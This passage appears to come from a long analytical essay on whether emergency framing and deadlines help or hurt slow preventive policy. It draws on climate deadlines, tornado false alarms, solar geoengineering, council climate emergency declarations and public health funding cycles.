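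Governments still can't safely wait for certainty, which will probably come when only the bluntest responses are left. Ord compares a minister who assumes that advanced AI is comfortably far off to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He thinks the wider world prepares too little for AI arriving early, while the specialists who worry most about it may prepare too little for it arriving late. An alarmingly early date could therefore help governments plan better but lead those specialists to plan worse.

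The choice between fast and slow work is also less stark than in the model, because some projects are useful on either schedule. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives the example of research aimed at an early arrival of the technology. Such research builds a community of researchers who can turn to other problems if there is more time. But detailed plans that rely on existing techniques are most valuable if time is short, and supporting politicians early in their careers is more valuable if it is long.

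### The case against climate deadlines

Climate campaigners have more experience with public deadlines than almost anyone. In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reported that warming was likely to reach 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate. Headlines turned 2030, the early end of that range, into a claim that 12 years remained to avoid catastrophe. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces this to a long effort to put a number on "dangerous" climate change. Negotiators first expressed the danger as a temperature limit. Scientists then found that peak temperature rises almost in proportion to total carbon dioxide emissions, so they could convert the limit into a carbon budget, the amount the world could still emit. The date when current emissions would use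 up that budget became a deadline, and research institutes in Canada and Germany put countdown clocks on their websites.

Asayama and colleagues accept that a date gives non-experts a sense of urgency that degrees and gigatonnes don't, and that it may have helped the youth climate movement. But they object that politicians under pressure to meet a deadline may look for ways to extend it. Politicians could let temperatures pass 1.5°C for a few decades and count the target as met once temperatures come back down. They could also cool the planet artificially, which would stop the warming without reducing emissions.

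The psychological part of their argument comes from research on scarcity, which suggests that people short of time concentrate harder on the matter at hand, neglect whatever seems less pressing, and borrow time without properly considering the consequences. A government short of time might likewise judge climate policies only by whether they meet a numerical target, and overlook whether they are fair or can last. In *Threshold, budget and deadline*, Asayama (2021) later extended the argument to temperature limits and carbon budgets, which he thinks encourage the same narrow thinking.

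These are reasons to expect displacement, not evidence that it happened. Asayama and colleagues give no example of a government that dropped a slow climate policy to meet a deadline, and the scarcity research studied individuals, not governments. In *What do we mean when we say climate change is urgent?*, Wilson and Orlove (2019) reviewed broader research on decisions under time pressure. They concluded that calling climate change urgent affects how much information people use, which options they consider, and the order in which they act, but that the effects probably differ in direction and size across people and organisations. Like Asayama and colleagues, they expect crisis talk to polarise people, especially if it offers no hope and no idea of what they could do.

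### Deadlines that have passed

Some climate deadlines have passed and can now be checked. On 1 August 2008 the New Economics Foundation, a British think tank, started a 100-month countdown to save the climate. The foundation's *One Hundred Months* (2008) predicted that by the end of the countdown, greenhouse gas concentrations would begin to exceed the level at which the world was still likely to avoid potentially irreversible climate change. Carbon Brief's *Can we estimate the tipping point into irreversible climate change?* (2012) reports that 50 politicians, think tank representatives and campaigners marked the halfway point with an open letter.

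The countdown ended on 1 December 2016. A few days later, the geographer Mike Hulme wrote in *Deadline-ism* (2016) that no tipping point had passed that week, and that nobody could know when one had. Campaigners and scientists were already offering new dates, including 2020, 2036 and 2050. Hulme, who later co-wrote the paper with Asayama, feared that such countdowns make people feel helpless before the date and cynical after it. He argued that it is never too late to reduce the harm, and that people should act out of care or duty rather than in response to a forecast.

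In 2017, Christiana Figueres, who had overseen the Paris Agreement as the UN's climate chief, and six co-authors set a deadline with more specific targets. They warned in *Nature* that the Paris temperature goals would become almost unattainable unless emissions began to fall by 2020. The legal scholar Jesse Reynolds checked their targets in Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020).

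| Target for 2020 | Latest figure Reynolds found |
|---|---|
| Renewables supply 30% of electricity | 26.4% in 2019 |
| Electric vehicles are 15% of new car sales | 2.6% in 2019 |
| Cities upgrade 3% of buildings a year to zero or near-zero emissions | Under 1.5% of buildings renovated at all in 2019 |
| $1 trillion a year for climate action | $546 billion in 2018 |
| More than $810 billion a year in green bonds | Perhaps $255 billion in 2019 |

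Emissions fell in 2020 only because of the pandemic, and by mid-June they had risen back to about 5 percent below the 2019 average. Reynolds found that the world had met none of the specific targets for which he had figures. He thinks missed deadlines discourage supporters and give opponents an argument to use against them, particularly if campaigners then move the date.

A missed target does not make a warning false, however. Governments and companies did not take the actions that Figueres and her co-authors listed. Their forecast for the stricter Paris goal may even have been right, since 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5°C warmer than pre-industrial times. The 100-month clock is harder to judge, because its threshold was a matter of probability and nothing visible would have happened on the day it ran out. The campaign used the words "likely" and "potentially" in its technical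 note, but few people read technical notes.

Mentioning uncertainty may also make a forecast less visible. Rode and Fischbeck (2021, *Apocalypse now?*) reviewed forecasts of climate catastrophe and found that those mentioning uncertainty had a smaller presence online. Scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than other forecasters. The public is therefore more likely to see forecasts that do not mention uncertainty, which look worst when the predicted date passes without a catastrophe.

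### What a deadline can coordinate

Defenders of deadlines can answer that slow measures need dates more than fast ones do. Electric cars save more carbon if their electricity is clean, and a car maker will hesitate to build a factory for them if nobody is building chargers. When everyone works towards the same year, each can invest with more confidence that the others will too. The Figueres essay set separate 2020 targets for power, transport, construction and finance to encourage this. Reynolds's figures show that the targets were not enough, but they don't show whether those industries would have done even less without them.

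Andrew Simms, who founded the 100-month campaign, also proposed that the British government use the 100 months for a Green New Deal modelled on Roosevelt's (quoted in Tax Research UK's *100 months to save the world*, by a member of the Green New Deal group). Ten months into the countdown, Simms (2009) wrote in *90 months and counting* that concern was growing but that British politics was more absorbed by its own failings. A campaigner's impression is weak evidence that the countdown worked, and his complaint about politicians suggests that it had not yet coordinated the people he most needed.

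OSHA's record supports the defence somewhat better, because its standards moved faster when Congress or the courts set time frames, though exemptions may explain part of the gain. In the model, cutting the law's delay from six years to three raises the rate at which the two measures are equally good from 13.9 to 35 percent, so at a rate of 33 percent the law is about as good as the plan. A deadline that makes officials finish the law sooner could therefore cancel the advantage it gives fast measures.

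A legislature can set such a deadline without predicting when the catastrophe will arrive. It can require a draft within a year and hearings within two, whatever it believes about h, and if it is wrong about the danger, no public prediction will have failed. The deadline may even help by using the mere urgency effect, since people who favour tasks with short deadlines would have a reason to work on the law. But the legislature has to care enough to set the deadline, and campaigners often claim that catastrophe is near because they see no other way to make it care.

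### False alarms and trust

Even a correct warning can look like a false alarm. If the average wait for a catastrophe is three years, there is a 37 percent chance that nothing will happen within three years. People who started out thinking that annual rates of 5 and 33 percent were equally likely should then give the higher rate only a 30 percent chance, so some loss of belief is reasonable. The usual worry is that they will lose more than that and stop listening to whoever raised the alarm. Ord expects this of forecasts that name a year, because most people take that year as when they may start complaining that nothing has happened.

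About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, so researchers can use real behaviour to test the worry that false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed people within a month of a severe weather event and asked what they had done. A county's false alarm ratio, the share of its warnings that were false alarms, helped to predict whether residents took protective action. But it did not predict how common residents thought false alarms were, which is odd if distrust explains their behaviour. Most earlier research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes had found no such cry-wolf effect.

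Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, where tornadoes kill more people than anywhere else in the country. Neither the false alarm ratio in a person's county nor the number of warnings issued there predicted whether the person took protective action. Respondents tended to overestimate how accurate the warnings were. Surprisingly, those who thought false alarms were more frequent were more likely to act on a warning.

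Other studies have found that false alarms do harm. Research by Simmons and Sutter, described by Lim and colleagues, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms, even after adjusting for the strength of the tornadoes and the length of the warning. This evidence is indirect, because it does not show how people responded to the sirens. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found that false alarms lowered trust in the National Weather Service and made people less willing to respond to future warnings. Tornadoes that forecasters had missed also did both, so withholding warnings to protect credibility is risky too.

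Research on false alarms is mixed, and even accounts of a single University of Washington experiment on winter weather differ. PreventionWeb presents it as the first evidence that false alarms reduce compliance with weather warnings, while Lim and colleagues cite it as finding that fewer false alarms made no significant difference. The practical advice is clearer. *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (PR Newswire, 2015) reports that people were more likely to trust and follow a warning that included a probability. *False alarms and near misses* (UCL Warning Research Centre, 2023) adds that agencies can limit scepticism by being open with the public.

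Warnings of a catastrophe that has never happened differ from tornado warnings in ways that probably make false alarms more damaging. A quarter of tornado warnings come true, so people have reasons to keep listening, but a campaigner who warns of an engineered pandemic has never correctly predicted one. Taking shelter also takes only an hour or so, while a licensing law takes years of work and money. A closer comparison may be the emergency siren in the town of Carnation, which also warns of a disaster that hardly ever happens and has repeatedly sounded by mistake. One resident told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, because "I just don't trust it anymore". Hers is only one account.

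### Solar geoengineering

The case for solar geoengineering is an unusually clear example of an emergency argument for a fast technical remedy. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example by spraying sulphur particles into the upper atmosphere. Emissions cuts take decades to slow warming, whereas solar geoengineering would be fast-acting, technically feasible and relatively cheap, according to the evidence summarised by Reynolds and Horton (2020). If the climate were about to pass a tipping point, it might be the only measure that could work in time.

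Solar geoengineering was obscure until Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued in 2006 that it might become the only way to escape extreme warming. Supporters of research into it then increasingly cited the possibility of a future climate emergency. Cost was another attraction. According to Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering*, the best-selling *SuperFreakonomics* brought the idea to a wide audience in 2009 by arguing that spraying particles would be far cheaper than cutting emissions. People can therefore prefer quick, cheap remedies even without a deadline, though a deadline strengthens that preference.

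Lawyers and political scientists doubted that anyone could show in time that a climate emergency existed. Under international law, a state may plead necessity to excuse breaking an obligation only if it faces a grave and imminent peril. Markusson, Ginn and colleagues (2014) argued in *'In case of emergency press here'* that such a plea would be difficult because scientists had limited ability to predict abrupt climate change. In *The Emergency Framing of Solar Geoengineering*, Horton (2015) defined an emergency as combining high risk, urgency and necessity, and thought that no plausible climate tipping point had all three at once. He also warned that declarations of emergency have historically led to repression, and concluded that researchers should stop framing solar geoengineering in terms of emergency.

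Asayama and colleagues object that solar geoengineering only delays warming. It holds the temperature down while carbon dioxide stays in the air, so the cooling has to continue indefinitely unless the world removes carbon on a large scale. In the model, the response plan did no harm to the law, but a fast measure that hides the symptoms could remove the pressure to finish the slow one. None of these critics shows, however, that the prospect of solar geoengineering has yet slowed any government's emissions cuts.

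Interest in the technology outlasted the emergency argument. In 2020, Horton and Reynolds described its expected effects and costs and treated it as a subject for ordinary research on environmental governance. Other researchers have proposed using it to reduce peak warming during a temporary overshoot, while emissions cuts and carbon removal take effect. That proposal doesn't depend on a sudden tipping point, but it does require the slow measures to succeed, because otherwise there is no date at which the cooling can stop.

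## Climate emergency declarations and what followed them

More than 2,300 governments have declared a climate emergency, according to *Beyond the words*, an article by Climate Emergency Declaration, a group that campaigns for such declarations. Most are local councils. These declarations are probably the largest set of cases in which public authorities have framed a long-term danger as an emergency.

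Darebin, a council in suburban Melbourne, made the first climate emergency declaration on 5 December 2016. Local governments had made 26 declarations by the end of 2018 and 919 a year later. *Motivations and Intended Outcomes in Local Governments' Declarations of Climate Emergency* (Ruiz-Campillo, Castán Broto and Westman, 2021) connects the surge with the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming and with movements such as Extinction Rebellion and the school strikes.

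### What a declaration does

A state of emergency usually gives the authorities extra legal powers. In Britain, for example, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations, which lapse after 30 days. A council's climate declaration is normally an ordinary resolution, which binds nobody outside the council and gives the council no new powers.

Declarations are often worded more like statements of fact than orders. In May 2017 the Municipal Association of Victoria, which represents the state's 79 councils, passed a motion submitted by Darebin. Climate Emergency Declaration reproduces the text, in which the association recognises that "we are in a state of climate emergency". Austin would have called this a statement, since the emergency is supposed to exist whether or not anyone votes. Ruiz-Campillo and colleagues argue that a declaration is also an act, because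 a council that makes one commits itself and others can hold it to account.

Such a promise could take the place of a plan. Councillors facing a packed public gallery can easily pass a motion that satisfies campaigners, which ends the pressure that might have produced a funded programme. In the German town of Villingen-Schwenningen, officials suggested that committing to a declaration "would not hurt". *Mapping the movement for climate change and health in England* gives the national example of Canada, which declared a climate emergency in June 2019 and whose government agreed to expand an oil pipeline the next day.

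A declaration could also commit a council to a plan. The motion can set a target year, order officials to report back by a fixed date and create a committee to monitor their progress. Officials seeking money to insulate public buildings can then cite the vote. Darebin City Council adopted a Climate Emergency Plan in 2017, within a year or so of its declaration. Its *DCC Climate Emergency Councils Resource* (2019) acknowledges that councils "do not hold all the levers" and presents local declarations partly as a way to get state and federal governments to act.

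A parliamentary motion of this kind, passed in response to the campaigner's warning about a new technology, would not stop the technology or finish the licensing law. It would help only if it ordered someone to complete the draft and provided money for the lawyers.

### Two reviews of the possible effects

McHugh and colleagues think that the result depends on what politicians expect to gain or lose. They describe four pathways:

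1. Politicians who see the emergency as an opportunity blame existing policy and push for treatment policy, which addresses the causes. The Green New Deal that American Democrats proposed is an example.
2. Politicians who see the emergency as a threat to the policies they prefer try to spread the blame, and may offer placebo policy to relieve the pressure.
3. Politicians who see no emergency now but expect a risk in future play down blame, which may make cross-party measures against the risk possible.
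4. Politicians who see no emergency at all leave policy as it is.

The same declaration could therefore lead to a serious programme in one council and no real action in another. Because the third pathway leads to prevention without alarm, a council that refuses to declare an emergency may still be taking preventive action.

The pathways are hard to test, because researchers tend to infer politicians' motives from the policies they adopt. If a researcher calls a policy a placebo because nothing came of it, and then says it failed because the politicians felt threatened, the explanation is circular. Researchers would do better to predict each council's pathway beforehand, for instance from the ruling party or the local importance of fossil fuel jobs.

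Placebo policy also occurs without an emergency frame. McHugh and colleagues cite research from 2011, five years before Darebin's vote, which found that more than 1,000 American municipalities had promised to cut emissions but that there were few ways to track whether they did. A council that declares an emergency and does little may be behaving as councils did before emergency declarations began.

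The other main review, led by James Patterson and also published in 2021, classifies the political effects of emergency frames and finds that they can go in opposite directions. Utrecht University's *Declaring sustainability issues as emergencies* explains that a declaration may focus public attention or leave people too frightened and guilty to act. It may give new groups a platform or strengthen their opponents by polarising the issue. Governments may decide faster but lose the time for what the reviewers call "puzzling", or working out politically feasible solutions. A frame that breaks up old arrangements can also create pressure to "return to normal" as soon as possible.

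Patterson and colleagues expect the dangers to be greater in polarised or authoritarian countries than in robust democracies. They recommend enough "productive friction" to hold politicians' attention without overwhelming anyone. This advice is sensible but hard to apply, because a council cannot know in advance how much friction is enough.

### What councils promised

Ruiz-Campillo and colleagues read 300 local declarations from 24 countries, covering more than 85 million people. They took all 148 available declarations from countries with relatively few, and 152 from larger towns and cities in the six countries with the most. They recorded the reasons each council gave and what it intended to do. A declaration could count under several headings.

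| Intended outcome | Declarations (of 300) |
|---|---|
| Fit in with strategies already under way | 79 |
| Make plans, such as a climate or transport plan | 57 |
| Push other levels of government to act | 39 |
| Educate citizens | 34 |
| Include climate change in impact assessments | 28 |
| Set specific targets | 26 |
| Create a committee or other body | 25 |
| Restrict future council decisions | 20 |
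| Mobilise money | 10 |
| Move away from fossil fuels | 7 |

Another 52 declarations had no identifiable intended outcome. The researchers concluded that most cities had not adopted plans that went much beyond what they already intended to do.

A declaration that moves no money or staff can hardly have taken them from other work. Given the low figure for money, the resource version of the displacement claim therefore implies that most of these declarations did little harm. The researchers also found no council using its declaration to justify undemocratic measures, which some scholars of securitisation had feared. Linda Westman, who worked on both this study and Patterson's review, says in Newswise's *Climate emergencies do they help* that the review found no evidence of climate emergencies being used for state control. But the councils had gained no exceptional powers, so their conduct is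 weak evidence of how a national government with such powers would act.

Harvey-Scholes (2019), in *Climate Emergency Declarations Accelerating Decarbonisation?*, looked at 249 reported declarations by British councils in September 2019. He found that 149 had both a plan and a deadline for cutting emissions and 88 lacked one or both. He found no information on the other 12. A "plan" here meant a decision to draw one up. Of the 237 declarations with information, 212 ordered an action plan or a report on what the emergency meant in practice. Councils with both a plan and a deadline tended to be larger, with a median population of 129,000, compared with about 53,000 for those lacking either.

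Planning appears in 19 percent of one set of declarations and 89 percent of the other. National differences may explain part of the gap, because nearly half of the international sample came from countries where few councils had declared an emergency. The researchers also used different categories, and Harvey-Scholes's was broad enough to include a report. Quoting only the lower figure can make the declarations look almost empty, while quoting only the higher one can make them look almost uniformly serious.

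UK councils had no explicit statutory carbon budgets, and very few had adopted a zero-carbon target with a firm date before declaring a climate emergency. Harvey-Scholes therefore thought that the declarations had raised councils' ambitions. Many of the new targets were set for 2030, however, and are open to the same objections as other climate deadlines.

*Crisis as catalyst?* (2025) argues that researchers should ask whether declarations change how cities govern, instead of measuring policy progress in a straight line. This is reasonable because a new committee, or a rule that every planning decision must consider emissions, could matter for decades before anyone can see the results. But this approach also makes it easy to credit a declaration with diffuse changes that nobody can check. By the narrower measure of what councils wrote down, only 25 of the 300 declarations promised a new body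 and 20 promised to restrict later decisions.

### London's boroughs

Between January 2019 and January 2020, 28 of London's 32 boroughs declared a climate emergency. For *What next for local government climate emergency declarations?*, Howarth, Lane and Fankhauser (2021) asked people close to the process what happened next. They interviewed five academics, six people from government or policy organisations and five from civil society.

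Several interviewees described the declarations as statements of intent. One pointed out that councils have emergency funds but were not using them for the climate. Another said that most of the action plans on council websites were still drafts, often a year or more after the declaration, and did not necessarily bring any resources. A third thought that many councils were continuing their existing policies unchanged. A policy official, however, believed that nearly every borough was doing more than before, whether or not it used the language of emergency. These are informed opinions, but the researchers did not check them against budgets or staff numbers.

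The boroughs that refused to declare are a poor comparison group. All 24 boroughs led by Labour or the Liberal Democrats declared an emergency, as did four of the eight led by the Conservatives. If the declaring boroughs later had stronger climate policies, the party in charge could explain the difference.

Bromley, one of the four boroughs that refused to declare an emergency, had set a net zero target of 2029, earlier than most of its neighbours. It argued that the emergency existed whether or not the council declared one, and that a target was better than words. Camden and Waltham Forest declared emergencies without setting a net zero date. Using declarations to measure commitment would therefore have ranked these three boroughs in the wrong order, at least on targets. The targets also varied in scope, since some covered everyone in the borough and others only the council's own activities.

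Only 3 of the 28 declarations mentioned adaptation, such as protecting homes from floods. This omission matters for local prevention because a borough's emissions cuts slow global warming only slightly, while its flood defences mostly benefit its own residents. Councils also have more control over flood response than over most emissions. The emergency frame may have drawn attention away from adaptation, or councils may have been handling it separately under older plans. Howarth and colleagues' evidence does not show which.

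### Plans and policies in Victoria

Victoria's councils started first, so their record is longer. *Climate emergency declarations by local governments – what comes next?*, a 2025 study that Climate Emergency Declaration summarises in *Beyond the words*, followed the 39 Victorian councils that had declared an emergency by the end of 2022. Of these, 34 developed dedicated climate action plans afterwards. The researchers checked 38 plans for five things: cutting emissions and adapting to climate change, collaboration, biodiversity, Indigenous knowledge, and justice. Thirty plans touched on all five, though many mentioned the last few only briefly.

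This is good evidence that declarations did not usually replace planning, since a council that saw its declaration as its whole response would have had no reason to write a plan. It is weaker evidence that the declarations caused the plans. All but one of the 39 councils belonged to regional climate alliances, which help their members develop climate policy, and the study did not include the 40 councils that had made no declaration. Climate Emergency Declaration's *Australia* cites earlier research from RMIT University to claim that declarations lead to a stronger response. That research covered 30 declaring councils, three of them in depth, so it also lacks a comparison with councils that made no declaration.

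*Implications of declaration of climate emergency on Australian local government policy* (2025) compared councils that had declared a climate emergency with councils that had not. It used a tool built on a large language model to search more than 90 policy documents from Victoria for signs of "climate emergency mode", a set of features that an emergency response should have. Policies from councils that had declared an emergency showed more of these features. Hicks used the same tool in a master's thesis, *Computational Analysis of Climate Policy* (2025), and found that declaring councils were more likely to have a recent policy specifically about the climate, and paid more attention to urgency, priorities and social justice. She had first asked policymakers from 11 councils whether they agreed with the tool's analysis of their own policies, and judged its performance satisfactory. However,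 the tool could not reliably attribute its answers to particular passages.

The article concludes that declarations influence policy and go "beyond symbolic politics", but its comparison does not support so firm a conclusion. A council that has declared an emergency will naturally write about urgency in its next policy, so part of the difference may be only in wording. Even an urgently worded policy may lack a budget. The finding about recent and dedicated climate policies is more persuasive, because a council cannot produce such a policy merely by changing its vocabulary.

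The larger difficulty is that councils chose whether to declare an emergency. According to *Australian local governments and climate emergency declarations* (Chou, 2021), the Australian councils that declared were reaffirming a longstanding leadership on climate. In the international sample, 71 of the 300 declarations cited the council's own history of environmental commitment, more than twice as many as cited local climate impacts. Councils like these would probably have had better climate policies than others even without a declaration.

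Selection could also hide a benefit. A council with a good programme has less room to improve, so a declaration might do most for a reluctant council that makes one under pressure. Researchers cannot distinguish these possibilities by comparing councils at a single date. They would need to know what each council's policies were like before the vote and how quickly they were improving.

### Behaviour and emissions

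Maennig and Rohde (2025), in *Does declaring a climate emergency impact consumer behavior?*, dealt with this problem better. They followed German districts from 2015 to 2023 and compared the market share of electric cars in districts with and without declarations. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other:

effect = (declaring districts after − before) − (other districts after − before)

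Suppose, with invented numbers, that electric cars rise from 2 to 15 percent of new registrations in districts that declared an emergency and from 1 to 14 percent elsewhere. Both groups gained 13 percentage points, so the estimated effect of declaring is zero, even though the declaring districts finish one point ahead. The method accounts for greener districts starting ahead, provided that both groups would have followed the same trend if nobody had declared an emergency.

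Maennig and Rohde found no significant difference in electric car registrations. This counts against the hope that a council's declaration will change what residents buy, though it does not rule out a small effect. It also fits the experiments in which the words "climate emergency" did little to change people's intentions. The finding is weak evidence about preventive governance, because car buyers respond to prices, chargers and national subsidies, which few councils control, and a declaration could improve a council's building standards without affecting car sales.

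None of these studies measured whether emissions fell faster after a declaration, and local statistics might not show such a change. Harvey-Scholes examined data for 114 British local authorities and found that councils' own buildings, vehicles and services generally produced less than 5 percent of the emissions in their areas. If a council that produced 5 percent of local emissions halved its own, the area's total would fall by 2.5 percent, which a cold winter or a factory closure could easily obscure. The London borough of Merton estimated that 97.5 percent of local emissions were outside its direct control. Councils can influence some of the rest through planning and transport, but more than half of those in the study had asked the national government for further action, mainly in the form of powers and money.

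### Taking the declarations back

Councils can reverse a climate emergency declaration with a vote, and some have done so since Ruiz-Campillo and colleagues repeated Hulme's remark that it is hard to see how anyone could undeclare one. Climate Emergency Declaration's *UK* describes the reversals up to September 2025, and the earlier of its two Australian cases dates from 2022.

Port Macquarie-Hastings, in New South Wales, declared a climate emergency in March 2021 and revoked it by seven votes to two in February 2022, after local elections. Mayor Peta Pinson argued that even the federal government had no legislative power to declare one. In Austin's terms, she was claiming the declaration had misfired. The council kept its Climate Change Response Policy but removed the word "emergency" from it, and said its work on emissions and adaptation would continue.

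The council of Mornington Peninsula, south of Melbourne, unanimously declared a climate emergency in 2019 and spent about A$11.7 million on climate programmes over three years. In April 2025 it voted six to five to end both the declaration and its Climate Emergency Plan. Deputy Mayor Paul Pingiaro, who led the repeal, said that he was not dismissing climate change but wanted measurable results, and complained that no trees had yet been planted under a A$534,000 urban forest plan. The council promised "practical" climate projects instead, each of which would have to be justified. Councillor Michael Stephens replied that the Climate Emergency Plan had coordinated the climate programme and made the council accountable for it.

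The two cases suggest that climate work survives more easily when it does not depend on the declaration. Port Macquarie-Hastings could drop the word "emergency" and keep its policy, whereas Mornington Peninsula's plan had the word in its title and was abandoned along with the declaration. Still, the majority in Mornington Peninsula objected to the spending as well as the label, and might have voted down the same plan under a different title.

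In England the reversals followed a change in party control. Reform UK, a right-wing party that opposes net zero targets, took control of Durham and Kent county councils in May 2025. Durham scrapped its declaration in July and declared a "social care emergency" instead. Kent scrapped its own in September. During the Durham debate, a Liberal Democrat councillor said the council's climate programmes had saved more than £13 million in the previous year. Scrapping a declaration does not by itself cancel such programmes, so whether they continue depends on later budgets. Reform councillors in Wiltshire also planned to challenge their council's declaration and net zero targets.

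Critics of emergency framing could argue that it made these programmes easier to attack. A declaration is easy to notice, and a new majority can repeal it in a single meeting. In Calgary, which declared an emergency in 2021, opponents have repeatedly cited a cost of $87 billion for the city's climate strategy. City staff explained that this was an estimate of what everyone, including households and businesses, would invest by 2050. When the campaign group described the dispute, the declaration was still in place, but the council had needed to spend time defending it.

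Reform, however, would presumably have opposed Durham's climate spending even if the previous council had never declared an emergency. A fair test would compare climate budgets in declaring and non-declaring councils that the same party took over. If budgets fell equally in both, the declarations would not explain the cuts. Reversals were also rare among the more than 600 British councils that had declared an emergency. In the month of Durham's vote, Chichester's council approved a new five-year Climate Emergency Action Plan.

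Instead of repealing its 2019 declaration, Pembrokeshire council in Wales set up a cross-party working group in July 2025 to examine the declaration's effects. The group's questions include whether the climate goals raised local taxes or diverted money from work against poverty, and whether the cost of decarbonising council housing held back the building of new homes. A projected budget gap prompted the review, so the group's members may be looking for savings. But they are asking whether the declaration harmed the council's other ongoing work, which the academic studies did not examine because they focused on climate policy.

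## Emergency money and organisation in public health, biosecurity and disaster management

American health officials have argued for decades that emergencies do little for their ongoing work and sometimes harm it. This argument is easier to check than similar ones about climate emergency declarations because records of public health budgets and staffing go back many years.

### Panic and neglect

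Public health funding follows a cycle that officials call panic and neglect. An outbreak frightens legislators, who vote for emergency funds. The funds often arrive late and expire within a few years, and health departments then return to their old budgets until the next outbreak. Bloomberg Law's *Decades of Yo-Yo Funding Hampering Covid-19 Response* (2020) reports that some health departments were still collecting data on paper and sending it by fax during the pandemic. Health leaders and advocates wanted steady base funding instead.

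Emergency money is poorly suited to paying for permanent staff. A department with a two-year grant can offer an epidemiologist a two-year job. Good candidates may prefer a permanent post elsewhere, and those who accept take their training with them when the grant ends. *Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) Cooperative Agreement* (2026), a briefing by Trust for America's Health, which campaigns for public health funding, warns that many states face "funding cliffs" as their emergency money expires. Regular grants can shrink too. In Columbus, Ohio, a preparedness grant paid for more than 20 staff in 2006 but only about 10 when Covid arrived, according to The Independent.

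The main federal preparedness grants go to every state and a few large cities. The table compares these grants with the one-off sums Congress approved for particular emergencies.

| Fiscal year | Emergency | Regular preparedness grants | One-off emergency funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 11 September and the anthrax letters | $940 million | Paid for the grants |
| 2009 | H1N1 influenza | About $750 million | $7.7 billion |
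| 2015 | Ebola | About $640 million | $5.4 billion |
| 2016 | Zika | About $660 million | $1.1 billion |
| 2020 | Covid-19 | About $675 million | Far more, in several laws |
| 2026 | None comparable | $735 million | None comparable |

The first grant figure comes from HuffPost's *Here's Just One Example Of Our Public Health Funding Crisis*, and the last from Trust for America's Health. Panic after the anthrax letters created the programme, and neglect has since eroded part of it. Consumer prices have risen by roughly 80 percent since 2002, so the 2026 grants buy less than half as much as the first ones did. But before the letters, the federal government gave states well under $100 million a year for this purpose, and even the lowest figure in the table is more than six times that.

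Emergency funding does not appear to have replaced regular funding at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main federal public health agency. If it had, the agency's core budget should have fallen after each large outbreak. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026), core funding stayed between about $6.5 billion and $8 billion from 2011 to 2021, a period that included Ebola and Zika. It rose in 2022 and 2023 and was $9.2 billion in 2026, although inflation has probably cancelled most of the increase.

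Most of the neglect would therefore probably have happened without emergency money. But the budget figures can't rule out that regular funding would have grown faster without it, because a legislator who expects to vote for emergency money later has less reason to pay for staff now.

The Zika response took money directly from preparedness. President Obama asked Congress for $1.9 billion in February 2016, and Congress approved a smaller sum only in late September. In the meantime, CDC moved about $44 million out of state preparedness grants to pay for the response. Congress replaced the money when it voted, but health departments had gone without it for months.

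The lack of a reserve did as much damage as the alarm. Congress has since created one that CDC can use without waiting for a vote. It received $800 million between 2019 and 2023, and by May 2023 CDC had spent $211 million of it on Covid, Ebola and mpox, according to GAO. A reserve like this makes officials less likely to take money from prevention staff, though it does not itself prevent outbreaks.

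Covid also weakened some of health departments' legal powers. Truthout's *Underfunding public health is a decision to let people die* reports that at least 26 states passed laws limiting public health powers, amid fights over business closures, mask mandates, vaccine requirements and quarantine. The pandemic probably caused this loss, since it is hard to see why so many legislatures would have acted without it. But legislators were reacting to months of restrictions and might not react the same way to a warning. Some also wanted a legitimate check on officials who had governed by decree, and requiring a vote to renew an order would not necessarily make the next outbreak worse.

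### What voters reward

Politicians may neglect preparedness because it wins them no votes, whether or not there has been an emergency. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this with American county records for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They added up federal spending in the three years before each election, separating relief (such as payments to farmers who had lost crops) from preparedness (such as flood control), and estimated how the vote for the president's party changed with each. They controlled for disaster damage, the party's previous vote in the county, lasting differences between counties, and national swings.

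Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. An increase in relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the party, or one extra vote for every $27,000. Only relief payments to individuals made a difference, while relief for public purposes, such as clearing debris, had no detectable effect. Voters may therefore be less opposed to prevention than the main result suggests, and may simply notice a cheque more readily than a public work.

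To estimate what preparedness was worth, Healy and Malhotra compared disaster damage with preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles. A 1 percent increase in spending went with a 0.105 percent fall in damage. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, which they counted as the three years before an election, and preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so:

damage averted per dollar = (0.00105 × $47.0 billion) / (0.01 × $670 million) ≈ $7.37

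This figure covers only one election cycle, but a flood wall lasts longer. Assuming 4 percent interest and 6 percent depreciation a year, the estimated lifetime saving is about $15 for each dollar spent on preparedness. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness.

The $15 estimate is imprecise, though people often quote it as exact. The standard error behind the one-cycle figure implies a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly $1.60 to $13, so preparedness probably paid for itself, but the size of the saving is uncertain. The estimate is also an average for projects that the government chose to fund. If officials had already picked the most urgent ones, the next dollar would save less.

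Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that voters do want prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69 percent would put prevention before relief and 20 percent would do the opposite. Majorities of Republicans and of people who distrust government also put prevention first. Support for prevention fell only modestly after respondents read arguments for relief, and respondents favoured hypothetical governors who had spent more on prevention. Outside the survey, ballot measures on disaster prevention passed about as often as others.

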